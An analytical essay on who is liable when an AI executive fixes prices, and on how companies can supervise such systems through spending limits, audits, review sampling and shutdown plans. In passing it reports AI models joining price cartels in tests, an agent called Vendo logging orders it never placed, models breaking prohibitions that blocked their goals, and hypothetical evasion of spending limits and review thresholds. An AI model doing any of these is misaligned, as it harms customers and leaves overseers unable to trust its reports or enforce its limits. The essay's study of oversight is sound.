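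People at each company chose to share the data and follow the recommendations, so none of these cases depends on attributing knowledge to the software. The pump maker's customers would have the weakest case if the two AI executives had kept prices high without emails or shared data, because the Sherman Act punishes agreements, and charging a high price is not one. Pricing agents have kept prices high this way in simulated markets, and Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) reports that even simple pricing algorithms can do so.

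A prosecutor has a harder task because she must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the company knowingly joined the cartel. American law normally treats a company as knowing only what its employees know, and here no employee knew about the cartel. Daniel Glad, an official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, has told companies to know what data go into their pricing tools and where the results go, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026). A company that ignored this advice was careless, but that does not prove it knowingly joined a cartel. The European Commission, by contrast, can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover for joining a cartel through negligence.

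### The directors

Customers who sue a director generally have to show that she took part in the cartel, for example by approving it or by letting it continue once she knew. Sitting on the board is not enough to make her liable. To convict her, a prosecutor must prove that she knowingly took part, and she could go to prison for up to ten years. A director who told the AI executive to maximise profit and never saw the emails would probably avoid both civil liability and conviction.

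Britain's rules on disqualifying directors are better suited to this case. When a company has broken competition law, a court can ban a director from managing companies for up to 15 years if she contributed to the breach, had reason to suspect it and did nothing, or should have known about it. A regulator could argue that anyone who gives software control of prices and an email account should check whom it emails.

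### The configuring firm and the model's developer

The firm that configured the AI executive wrote its instructions and connected it to the company's email. The customers have no contract with this firm, and courts rarely award damages for carelessness that causes strangers only financial loss. Their best argument is that the firm helped to organise the cartel. Foley & Lardner's *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Atlantic City Hotel-Casinos* (2026) describes a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy, in which a central party (the hub) coordinates the prices of several competitors (the spokes). The customers must also prove a "rim", an agreement among the competitors to use the hub to coordinate prices.

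If one firm configured both AI executives and told each to respect the other's minimum price, it could be the hub of a cartel even if it sold no pumps itself. In 2015 the EU's highest court upheld fines on AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy that had organised meetings for cartels of chemical companies. But a firm that only wrote "avoid price wars" in the instructions may not have known that this could raise prices. The pump maker has a better claim against the firm, for breach of contract, if the firm promised a system that would obey the law.

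The model's developer is further removed, since it supplies the same model to thousands of companies and its terms of use normally forbid illegal conduct. Published tests, such as those in which Claude Opus 5 joined price cartels, could make it harder for a developer to claim that nobody foresaw the danger. But a developer can foresee that its model might fix prices without having joined this cartel.

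| Party | What the customers must prove | What a prosecutor must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump maker | Agreement with a rival, and the overcharge | That the company knowingly joined | No employee knew |
| Director | Her personal part in the cartel | That she knowingly took part | She never saw the emails |
| Configuring firm | That it helped to organise the cartel | That it knowingly did so | Its instructions may look harmless |
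| Model developer | That it joined the cartel, or owed the customers a duty of care | That it knowingly joined | It knew of a general danger, not of this cartel |

### Whose knowledge counts

The best-known judgment on what a company knows when its software acts alone comes from a dispute over cryptocurrency. In *Quoine v B2C2*, the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) had to decide whether B2C2, a trading company, knew that the traders on the other side of its sales were making a mistake. The events went like this:

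1. B2C2 traded on a platform run by Quoine. Its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set its software to sell the currency ether for 10 bitcoin if the platform's list of orders was nearly empty. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.
2. In April 2017, Quoine failed to make some necessary changes to its systems, and the list of orders ran down.
3. Quoine's software then closed the positions of two customers who had traded with borrowed money, and bought ether for them at the best price available. This was B2C2's price, about 250 times the normal one.
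4. Boonen saw the trades the next morning and emailed Quoine about a "major" database breakdown. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because B2C2 knew that the buyers had made a mistake. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the court looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. It asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the price, and whether he was trying to exploit such mistakes. B2C2 won because Boonen had chosen the price mainly to protect the company if something unexpected happened.

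Under this test, a programmer needs to foresee only the type of mistake, not the exact one. Someone who tells an AI executive to find rivals willing to hold prices up could not defend himself by saying he had never heard of this particular agreement. The test also covers what a person running the software learns later. If the pump maker's sales director finds the emails in March and lets the AI executive carry on, the company counts as knowing from March. The court noted that deliberately ignoring the obvious also counts as actual knowledge, so the sales director would be treated as knowing if she refused to open a folder because she suspected what was in it, but she may not be if it never occurred to her to look.

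The judgment is about contracts rather than cartels, and it depends on B2C2's software being deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input. Boonen chose the price of 10 bitcoin himself, whereas nobody chose the $1,200 price for the pump maker. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for an artificial intelligence that could be said to "have a mind of its own".

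Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought if he had known what was happening. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, as Boonen did the next morning. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote. His test would work better for AI executives because it does not require finding a programmer who had the relevant state of mind. An honest sales director who read the emails would recognise a cartel immediately. However, Mance proposed the test for cancelling trades that nobody had expected, and convicting a company of a crime because of what an imaginary employee would have known is a much bigger step.

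### Treating software like an employee

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, has proposed a more general solution. In *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2019), he explains that American law attributes employees' mental states to their company under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*. The doctrine cannot apply to algorithms, because they are not employees and have no mental states in law. Looking for a guilty programmer helps only occasionally, since everyone involved may be innocent. He fears that companies will therefore replace employees with algorithms too early, in order to avoid liability for misconduct.

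He argues that if a company uses an algorithm to do an employee's job, a court should attribute to the company the mental state it would infer if employees had behaved the same way. A salesman who emailed a rival and agreed on a minimum of $1,200 would obviously have known what he was doing, so the court would treat the pump maker as having known too. The court would not have to decide whether a language model has intentions.

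Diamantis (2022) argues in *Employed Algorithms* that a company should be liable for harm caused by an algorithm it "employs," meaning one it substantially controls and substantially benefits from. The pump maker meets both conditions because it sets the AI executive's goal, can switch it off, and keeps the $10 million. The developer controls the model's training but gains only its usual fees, so it would probably not count as the employer.

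Parity is fair to companies in one important respect, because they already answer for employees who break the law against instructions. It helps less when people doing the same thing would be innocent. Diamantis counts algorithms' settling on matching high prices as a harm that deserves investigation. But managers may lawfully watch each other's prices and decide not to undercut, so parity would let their software do the same. Parity is also hard to apply to conduct that no employee could match, such as adjusting ten thousand prices every minute in response to a rival. In a later essay, *Vicarious Liability for AI*, Diamantis concludes that most available models for holding companies liable for AI fail the criteria he sets.

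*Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes to measure what a company knows by how easily and reliably its information systems can retrieve a fact. The pump maker would know about its cartel, because a search of its mail server would find the emails in seconds. This measure is hard to limit, since a large company might then know nearly everything in its archives, including complaints nobody had reason to search for.

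### California's ban on one defence

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, addresses a narrower problem. Under Civil Code section 1714.46, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". The rule covers the pump maker, the configuring firm and the developer.

The ban does not make any of them liable. Customers must still prove every part of their claim, and defendants can still dispute whether they caused the harm or could have foreseen it, or argue that others were at fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". As the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted, state law already made people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care.

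The pump maker could therefore no longer say that its AI executive acted alone, but it could still deny that an agreement existed, and might add that no human knew of one. The courts would have to decide whether this is a permitted denial or the banned defence reworded. The section is also part of California's civil law, so it does not help a prosecutor or change the federal Sherman Act.

### The EU's rules on defective products

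The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for some harms even if they were not careless. The injured person must still prove that the product was defective and caused the damage. Software now counts as a product. The directive covers products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026, a date corrected by the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026).

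Under the directive, a court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can then try to disprove it. A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. It cannot limit its liability to the victim by contract.

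The pump maker's overcharged customers get nothing under the directive. It compensates only natural persons, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they do not use for work at all. In the preamble, the European Union names pure economic loss and discrimination as harms that do not trigger liability by themselves. The directive therefore excludes much of the harm an AI executive is likely to cause, since such a system acts mainly through prices, contracts and job offers.

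The result would be different if the AI executive had cancelled a safety test and a pump had exploded in someone's cellar. The pump maker would have to compensate the victim regardless of who or what had made the decision, and nobody would need to establish what information the software had. The victim might also sue the AI system's provider, which the preamble treats as a manufacturer, but would have to argue that the AI system was defective. A firm that substantially modified the system could count as a manufacturer too.

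In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have covered more cases. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that the defendant was at fault, courts could also have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it foresaw no agreement on the proposal, and withdrew it that October. Claims for purely financial harm therefore depend on competition law, contract law and each country's general rules on fault.

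### Whether directors' insurance covers AI decisions

Most large companies buy directors' and officers' insurance, which pays the legal costs of people sued over their work for the company, and often the settlement too. Traditional policies do not mention AI, so insurers would treat a claim about an AI executive's cartel like any other claim. Some insurers are now adding AI exclusions. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for these and other liability policies, which removes cover for claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI. Read literally, the exclusion could leave a director without cover because she asked a chatbot to summarise the board papers.

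A board's cover therefore depends on its own policy and can change at each annual renewal. Under an older exclusion, policies usually stop paying once a court has made a final finding that a person acted dishonestly. Many jurisdictions also do not allow insurance against fines. A director would lose her cover if she fixed prices herself, but would probably keep it if she knew nothing about the AI executive's emails.

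### The accountability gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that the problem extends beyond gaps in statutes. People are normally responsible for a machine if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, so it would be unfair to blame them. Society then has to give up such machines or accept an accountability gap, in which nobody is responsible for some harms.

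The usual reply is that someone always chose to deploy the system. The pump maker's board gave software control of prices, told it to maximise profit and let it email competitors. The board did not need to foresee the $1,200 to know that this was risky. Courts readily make dog owners pay for bites, even though owners cannot predict whom their dog will bite.

The reply is convincing about compensation but less so about punishment, because choosing to run a risk is different from fixing prices on purpose, and usually less serious. Several people and firms may also have contributed to that choice. The board approved a budget, a manager picked the vendor, the configuring firm wrote the instructions and the developer trained the model, and each might have acted reasonably on what it knew. The reply also works only if someone behind the system can pay, which is why a company with no human members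 would be such a problem.

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human may take the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the system and the company that built it.

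Suppose the pump maker has a pricing clerk approve the AI executive's 400 price changes a day, which gives her 72 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. She sees the new price but not the emails behind it. After the cartel comes to light, the records show her approval for every price and no approvals from the directors who designed her job. She appears to have made the decisions, and under rules that depend on human knowledge, she may be the only person a lawyer can question about them.

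The case of the self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, while Uber was testing it, is less clear-cut. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault for looking at her phone, but Uber had given her a job that people do badly, watching a machine that almost never needs help.

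### Why an AI executive is harder to deter

Liability is also meant to prevent harm, and an AI executive weakens its deterrent effect on individuals. Suppose the pump maker has a 20% chance of having to pay the $30 million. Its chief executive receives 5% of whatever the company expects to net. There is also a 20% chance that a court will disqualify him over the cartel, which would cost him $5 million in lost earnings.

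| Decision-maker | Expected gain | Expected penalty | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | $10 million | 20% × $30 million = $6 million | +$4 million |
| Human chief executive | 5% × $4 million = $0.2 million | 20% × $5 million = $1 million | −$0.8 million |
| AI executive | None of its own | None of its own | Follows the company's +$4 million |

The cartel would be profitable for the company but not for the human executive who would have to arrange it, so he declines. His conflict of interest with the company, which economists would usually want to remove, protects customers in this case. An AI executive that maximises the company's expected profit has no such conflict, so it would arrange the cartel.

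Human executives still form cartels. A founder who keeps 30% of the gain would expect to make $1.2 million, more than the $1 million he risks, and others underestimate their chances of getting caught. An AI executive may also refuse to join one for reasons unrelated to penalties, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Andon Labs' tests. But that restraint came from its training, so a legislature cannot strengthen it by raising a fine.

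The law can still deter the people who choose and supervise the AI executive if it can hold them responsible. Suppose the chair of the board has the same 5% share and the same $5 million to lose. If not knowing about the emails cuts her chance of disqualification from 20% to 2%, her expected loss is $0.1 million, half of what she expects to gain. So she has a good financial reason not to find out what the AI executive is doing.

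### Strict liability, compulsory insurance or a named person

Under strict liability, a company would pay for harm caused by its AI system even if nobody knew about the harm or was careless. Suppose a cartel earns the company $10 million, and the company has a 20% chance of having to pay $30 million for it. If strict liability made claims easier to win and raised that chance to 40%, the expected penalty would rise from $6 million to $12 million, and the company would lose $2 million on average. A fine of more than $50 million would remove the profit even if the chance stayed at 20%, but strict liability would also compensate victims.

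Strict liability also penalises careful companies, which might give up useful systems. That risk is acceptable where the harm is clear, as when a pump explodes, but it is harder to justify when the alleged harm is a high price. If courts did not have to find an agreement between competitors to fix prices, they would have to decide what pumps ought to cost, and every company whose software charged more would be unsure whether it had broken the law.

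Neither higher fines nor strict liability works against a company that cannot pay. If the pump maker can pay no more than $20 million, a 40% chance of losing everything has an expected cost of only $8 million, and the cartel is profitable again. Compulsory insurance would ensure that customers were compensated, as it does for victims of car accidents. Insurers could also charge less to companies that limited whom their AI executive may contact.

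Insurers would find harm caused by AI executives harder to price than car accidents. They have seen millions of car accidents, mostly unrelated, but they have little experience of AI executives, and a fault in one popular model could produce claims from thousands of companies in the same week. Insurance also weakens deterrence if the premium does not reflect the company's conduct. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for strict liability and compulsory insurance for high-risk AI systems, but the Commission left both out of its 2022 proposal.

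Naming a responsible person restores the individual's stake. Britain does this in finance, where banks must assign their main activities to named senior managers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can fine or ban a manager if a breach happens in her area and she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. It does not have to prove that she knew. A manager in the chair's position could no longer protect herself by not looking, because failing to look would itself be the breach. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI*, published in November 2026, sets out what the regulator expects of financial firms that deploy AI agents.

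The rule also encourages companies to appoint someone who will take the blame without having control. The pump maker could give its pricing clerk the title and keep the controls elsewhere. To prevent this, the law would have to require that the named person can read the AI executive's messages, limit its powers and switch it off without the chief executive's consent. She would also have to be senior enough to use that authority when the system is making money. Her liability cannot replace the company's, because no manager could repay the customers $10 million. For a cartel like this one, it would be most sensible to make the company pay compensation whatever its staff knew, and to put a senior manager's career at risk if she did not supervise the system.

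## How people can supervise an AI executive

A manager whose career depends on an AI executive's conduct needs practical ways to control it. Her company has to specify which decisions the AI may make, how much it may spend, what it must record, and who can stop it. She also has to choose which decisions to review, because the AI will make far more than she can read.

### Dividing decisions between the AI system and people

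Yuki Capital, a small company that owns several online businesses, has published its rules for an AI chief executive. It gave Claude the post on 22 January 2026, under the company's human founder. An account written in the AI system's name describes three levels of authority:

- **The AI system decides alone** on analysis, documentation and keeping its files consistent.
- **The AI system proposes and the founder approves** strategic recommendations that affect products.
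- **Only the founder decides** anything involving money, customer communication or production code, the software that customers actually use.

Despite its title, Claude was at first closer to an AI adviser than an AI executive. The account estimates its autonomy at about 15% but doesn't explain the calculation. But even the unrestricted level is riskier than it looks, because an adviser gains real authority through its analysis, and the founder relies on Claude's analysis to understand most of the business.

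Rules based on the kind of decision are easy to enforce because the company can, for example, withhold the bank password. But they apply equally to a $5 purchase and a $50,000 one. A larger company also needs thresholds based on how much a mistake would cost and whether anyone could undo it.

Suppose a proposal has a probability *p* of being a mistake, and a reviewer notices a mistake with probability *d*. An unnoticed mistake costs *L*, after the company has reversed whatever it can. If a review costs *c*, requiring approval is worthwhile when

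*pdL* > *c*

If 20 minutes of a manager's time costs $30, one proposal in 50 is a mistake and she notices half of the mistakes, requiring her approval is worthwhile when *L* exceeds $3,000. *L* is often very different from the price. If the pump maker can return a $10,000 batch of steel for a 10% fee, it risks only $1,000, so the AI executive can order the steel without approval. Cancelling a $300 pressure test could cost millions if a pump explodes, so that decision should require a person's approval.

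In the formula, the threshold also depends on how attentive the reviewer is. If the manager notices only one mistake in ten, the threshold rises to $15,000 because her approval of smaller decisions is no longer worth $30, even though those decisions are no safer than before.

### Why spending limits must be cumulative

An AI executive that can spend up to $1,000 per decision without approval, and makes 2,000 decisions a week, could spend $2 million a week without asking anyone. It might do so by placing many small orders that each look reasonable, without trying to evade the limit.

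The company therefore needs a limit on total spending, such as $50,000 in any seven-day period. A limit that resets on the first of the month would let the AI system spend a full month's allowance on the 31st and another the next day. The total should count commitments as well as payments. The rent on Andon Market was $7,500 a month, but signing its three-year lease committed Andon Labs to $270,000.

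The same limit must cover the combined spending of all agents working under the AI executive, because fifty purchasing agents with $20,000 each can spend $1 million. It should also cover every way of giving money away. In Project Vend, the AI chief executive cut discounts but tripled refunds, so a limit on discounts alone would have missed much of the loss. The bank or payment system should enforce the limit.

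### Records and independent audit

Yuki Capital keeps a log of every meaningful decision. Each entry gives the date, who decided, the options considered, the reasons and the expected outcome, with space for lessons learned later. One entry records that Claude recommended launching a text-rewriting product over a weekend without waiting to polish it, because visits to the site had collapsed after the company put up a page asking people to wait.

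The expected outcome is probably the most useful part of the log for a supervisor, because anyone can compare it with what happened, while the stated reasons may not be what produced the decision. The log is in a GitHub repository, which normally keeps earlier versions of files, so any later change to a forecast should be visible.

An AI executive that writes its own log can write false entries, as Andon Labs' purchasing agent Vendo did when it recorded orders it had not placed. Yuki Capital partly guards against this by taking its figures directly from outside services, including the payment company Stripe, through programs that can read the data but not change it.

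An independent auditor should choose the decisions to examine herself, get receipts from banks and suppliers, and rerun some decisions with one fact or instruction changed. If she uses AI for this, it should be a different model from the AI executive's. She should report to the board, so that the manager who chose the AI executive cannot soften her findings. At Yuki Capital, the founder set up the experiment and reviews its results himself, which is reasonable when he is the one who would lose the money.

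### Stopping and replacing the system

Shutting down an AI executive may not stop the work it has started. Its purchasing agents may keep buying, and suppliers may still be acting on its emails. The person in charge therefore needs a way to cancel all its passwords and payment cards at once, and a list of unfinished business so that someone else can take over.

Someone also has to be able to take over. If the pump maker dismissed its buyers two years ago, it might find that switching off the AI system stops the factory. The directors would still have the right to switch it off but would hardly ever dare. A company could test whether its staff can take over by running without the AI executive for one day every few months.

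Supervision is also easier if the model does not resist it. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, meant to govern how it trains its own models. *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI* (Tilo, 2026) quotes the draft's "single overriding objective" that people keep meaningful control over AI. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

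Suppose the pump maker's AI executive must obtain valves by Friday, but the order would exceed its spending limit. Under Microsoft's draft, it should report that it will miss the deadline rather than split the order among three agents to get around the limit. The factory might stand idle on Monday, and some owners would be annoyed, but a spending limit is of little use if the AI system works around it.

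Nobody knows yet how well this will work. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that Microsoft had not begun to use the draft in training. It planned to revise the text after a six-week public consultation and use it from 2027. In tests, models have broken plain prohibitions that stood in the way of their goals, so a written ranking does not guarantee that a model will follow it. Microsoft says the code does not replace other safety, legal and governance processes.

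### How much one person can review

Skyfall, a start-up, plans to put an AI system in charge of a software company. Its chief executive says human chief executives make "hundreds of decisions every week", according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO*. An AI executive that also sets prices and answers suppliers could easily make 2,000 a week. A person who spends 20 minutes reviewing each decision can review 100 of them, or 5%, in about 33 hours. Reviewing all 2,000 in that time would take 20 people, or one person spending a minute on each.

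She could review 100 decisions chosen at random or the 100 largest. Suppose that in one week the AI executive places a bad $60,000 order, wrongly refuses 40 small refunds, and cancels the $300 pressure test. For each kind of mistake, the table shows the chance that she reviews at least one instance.

| What she reviews | Bad $60,000 order | Any of 40 wrong refusals | Cancelled $300 test |
|---|---|---|---|
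| 100 at random | 5% | 87% | 5% |
| The 100 largest | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| The 60 largest and 40 of the rest at random | 100% | 57% | 2% |

Random review is good at finding mistakes that the AI system repeats, which are common because it tends to treat similar cases alike. But it will usually miss a disastrous mistake that happens only once. Reviewing the largest decisions catches expensive mistakes but leaves small decisions unchecked, and an AI system that learned the threshold for review could keep its orders just below it. Combining the two methods works better than using either alone, but it would still almost always miss the cancelled test. To catch that, the company needs a rule that a person must approve every change to safety testing, whatever the change costs.

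Random review also gives a rough measure of how far to trust the system. If the manager checks 100 random decisions in a week and finds nothing wrong, she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%. The system could still be making up to 60 bad decisions a week. After ten weeks with no errors found, that limit falls to about 0.3%, or six a week, and the company might reasonably raise some thresholds. If the vendor replaces the model, she has to start counting again.

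### Whether human approval is a real check

These figures hold only if the manager recognises a mistake when she sees it. Research on **automation bias**, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, suggests that she often won't.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch gauges in a simple flight simulator, some with a computer aid that usually told them when to act. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid's recommendation contradicted reliable gauges, students followed it about 65% of the time. In later work, Skitka and her colleagues found that making people accountable for their accuracy reduced such errors, but adding a second crew member did not. Requiring two people to approve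 an AI executive's decisions may therefore prevent fewer errors than a company expects.

Experienced reviewers are better at catching an AI system's mistakes, but they still miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Unlike a manager reviewing a proposed acquisition, the radiologists had the evidence in front of them, and their tasks had correct answers.

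In an experiment closer to executives' own work, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research*, asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the AI chipmaker Nvidia. As Çelebi (2025) explains in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, each saw a chart of recent prices and privately forecast what the price would be in a month. Some then consulted ChatGPT, while the others talked to colleagues. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and overconfident, and their revised forecasts were less accurate than their first ones. Those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and more accurate.

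The result on accuracy is less secure than it sounds, because it depends on how one company's shares happened to perform. If Nvidia's price had risen sharply, the optimistic forecasts might have been more accurate. The increase in optimism doesn't depend on the price, and the model may have caused some of it. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that language models' forecasts follow recent trends in share prices too closely. The forecasts were also too optimistic on average, and their ranges were too narrow. Executives who had just looked at a chart of Nvidia's rise may have picked up both faults from the model.

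Companies are often advised to have reviewers form their own view before they see the AI system's recommendation. The executives in the Nvidia experiment did this, and ChatGPT still made their forecasts worse. Talking to colleagues worked better, so an approver should probably discuss important proposals with another person who has not read the AI system's arguments. The experiment did not test whether such a discussion would undo the effect of having consulted ChatGPT.

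A company can also test how well its reviewers catch mistakes. Airports do this by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff examine. The pump maker could slip ten proposals with known mistakes into the queue each month. If its manager approved eight of them, *d* would be about 20%, and the directors would know that her approval was weak evidence that a proposal was sound. They should then probably give her fewer proposals and more time for each, because even a conscientious reviewer would do badly with one minute per decision.

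Even an attentive reviewer can weaken a review by steering the AI's answer beforehand. At Andon Market, people reviewed the AI executive's recommendation to dismiss a worker after their own prompting had helped produce it.

### The pressure to remove the human

Review is expensive and slow. At $90 an hour, one reviewer costs about $156,000 a year and covers 5% of the AI executive's decisions. Reviewing all of them would cost more than $3 million a year. The pump maker will also sometimes lose a sale if it waits a day for approval while a rival changes its prices every ten minutes.

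An article on leadership in Fortune (2026) warns that a company that sends every meaningful choice through people "becomes its own bottleneck". It recommends giving people and AI agents a clear shared outcome and clear constraints, so that they can act without constantly asking. This is good advice for prices and stock orders, but much less useful for decisions where the company cannot fully state the outcome it wants, which are mostly the ones it wanted people to approve.

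Yuki Capital's January rules reserved production code for the founder. *Yukicapital Board Review 3* (2026) described three automated routines working on that code by 12 April, only 80 days after Claude's appointment. One looked for new AI models every night and proposed changes. Another read error logs each morning, wrote repairs and put them directly into the live software. The company limited this second routine to code that handles errors. That restriction is sensible but incomplete, because a bad repair to such code could keep a problem out of the next morning's log without fixing it.

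The founder may have been right to allow this, because software repairs are frequent, easy to check and usually reversible. But the company had said from the start that it wanted an AI system that almost never needed approval, so it was looking for reasons to extend Claude's authority. A company in that position should decide in advance what evidence would make it take authority back.

It is unclear how many larger companies are under the same pressure. The World Economic Forum's *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority* (2026) describes a shift from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. However, its leading examples are Andon Labs' shop and café, whose aim, it says, was to see what happens, not to make money. Companies feel little pressure from rivals that remove their reviewers and lose money, but that would change if one of those rivals began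 to earn more.

Companies might drop their human reviewers even if they would all prefer that everyone kept them. A company that kept its reviewers would bear the cost alone, while much of the benefit would go to customers and the public. Regulators can change this by requiring every company to have people review certain decisions. Insurers can also encourage review by charging more to cover an unsupervised system.

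### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that many such decisions, each sensible by itself, could cost humanity its influence over its own institutions. No AI system would need to rebel or even to want power. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers.
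2. As AI systems become better and cheaper at this work, competition pushes institutions to replace people with them.
3. Institutions that need people less have less reason to respond to them, and people lose the income and knowledge they would use to object.
4. Each loss makes the others worse. For example, companies that employ few people could use their profits to lobby for laws that suit them, and governments that depend on those companies for taxes would be inclined to agree.

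A version of this could happen inside the pump maker. Its directors replace the buyers with AI, then the sales managers, then the reviewers, and profits rise each time. After ten years they still have the legal power to reverse all of this, but nobody at the company remembers how to buy steel. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears something similar on a larger scale, worrying that within 5 to 20 years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore" (quoted in Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

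One objection is that people would still own the companies, so if AI systems do what their owners want, the owners can ask them whether this is happening and tell them to stop. Kulveit and colleagues reply that making each system obey its own user does not solve a problem between users. The pump maker's AI executive could honestly tell its owners that dismissing the last reviewers would add to a harmful trend, but that keeping them would mean losing business to a rival that dismissed its own.

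That reply is convincing about competition but less so about the final result. People have solved similar problems with laws, for example by banning child labour when each factory had a reason to use it. The same AI systems could make it easier to draft such laws and detect violations. Economists might add that people can keep earning a living even if machines are better at everything, as long as they do the work where their disadvantage is smallest. But this doesn't guarantee a good wage or political influence.

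The argument is also hard to test. A country that delegates many decisions and stays prosperous might be a counterexample, or it might be at an early stage. Kulveit and colleagues have identified a plausible mechanism, but not how fast it works or when it becomes irreversible. The argument still gives a single company a practical reason to keep some people who could run the business without the AI system, even in years when they seem unnecessary.

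### AI on both sides of a shareholder vote

Shareholders are supposed to be a final check on directors, and some large investors have begun to use AI to decide how to vote. In January 2026, JPMorgan Chase's asset management business stopped using proxy advisers, the outside firms that recommend how investors should vote at company meetings. The Wall Street Journal reported that the business would instead use its own AI system, Proxy IQ, for votes at American companies, and that the system would analyse data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and make recommendations to portfolio managers.

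AI systems could now be on both sides of the vote. Suppose the pump maker's AI executive drafts a proposal to raise its own spending limit and a report justifying it. An investor's AI system reads the report and recommends voting yes, and a portfolio manager with hundreds of other votes to cast that week agrees. People formally made both decisions, but perhaps nobody examined the argument. If both systems use the same model, the reasoning that produced the report may also lead the investor's system to recommend approval. A dishonest company could also test drafts on popular models until they recommended voting yes.

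Before investors used AI to decide their votes, few read company reports carefully. Two proxy advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis, have dominated the American market, and some investors followed their recommendations almost automatically. An AI system that reads every report may well do better. If investors use different systems with different instructions, one adviser's mistake no longer affects thousands of votes.

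AI could also give shareholders more influence. Hart and Zingales wanted shareholders to vote on questions about a company's goals, but most people would answer only a few. An AI system that knew a shareholder's views could answer hundreds on her behalf. She would have the same supervision problem as the pump maker's board, on a smaller scale, and should read at least a few of the AI's votes each year.

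### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, the leaders of the largest AI companies argued in public about how far delegation to AI should go. On 25 November, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that, according to sources, a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should hand some decision-making power to superintelligent AI (systems far more capable than people). Some employees reportedly thought this would happen and, in many cases, should.

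According to Mills, supporters of handing control to AI argue that once it has proved better than people at curing diseases or averting disasters, people would have no good reason to keep control and might even do wrong by keeping it. They compare this with self-driving cars, which they say people should use if statistics show they are safer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they decided less well.

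Rival executives objected without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Castro reports that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Critics told Mills that giving up some decisions could gradually lead to giving up free will.

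Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he, too, called letting AI govern "a terrible idea". He distinguished this from letting AI complete a task such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, about which he had mixed views. He accepted that companies might need to limit how autonomously AI builds the next AI systems, and to slow some uses so that people could adapt to losing jobs. Axios stood by its report.

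The two sides' stated positions are close. Amodei accused rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control for commercial and political advantage, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, agreed with him about the slogans. Mills gives the charge some support, reporting that some AI leaders privately worry that talk of handing over decisions feeds a public backlash. But all these companies, including Anthropic, sell systems that do more and more work without people, so their statements are weak evidence of where any of them would stop handing over decisions.

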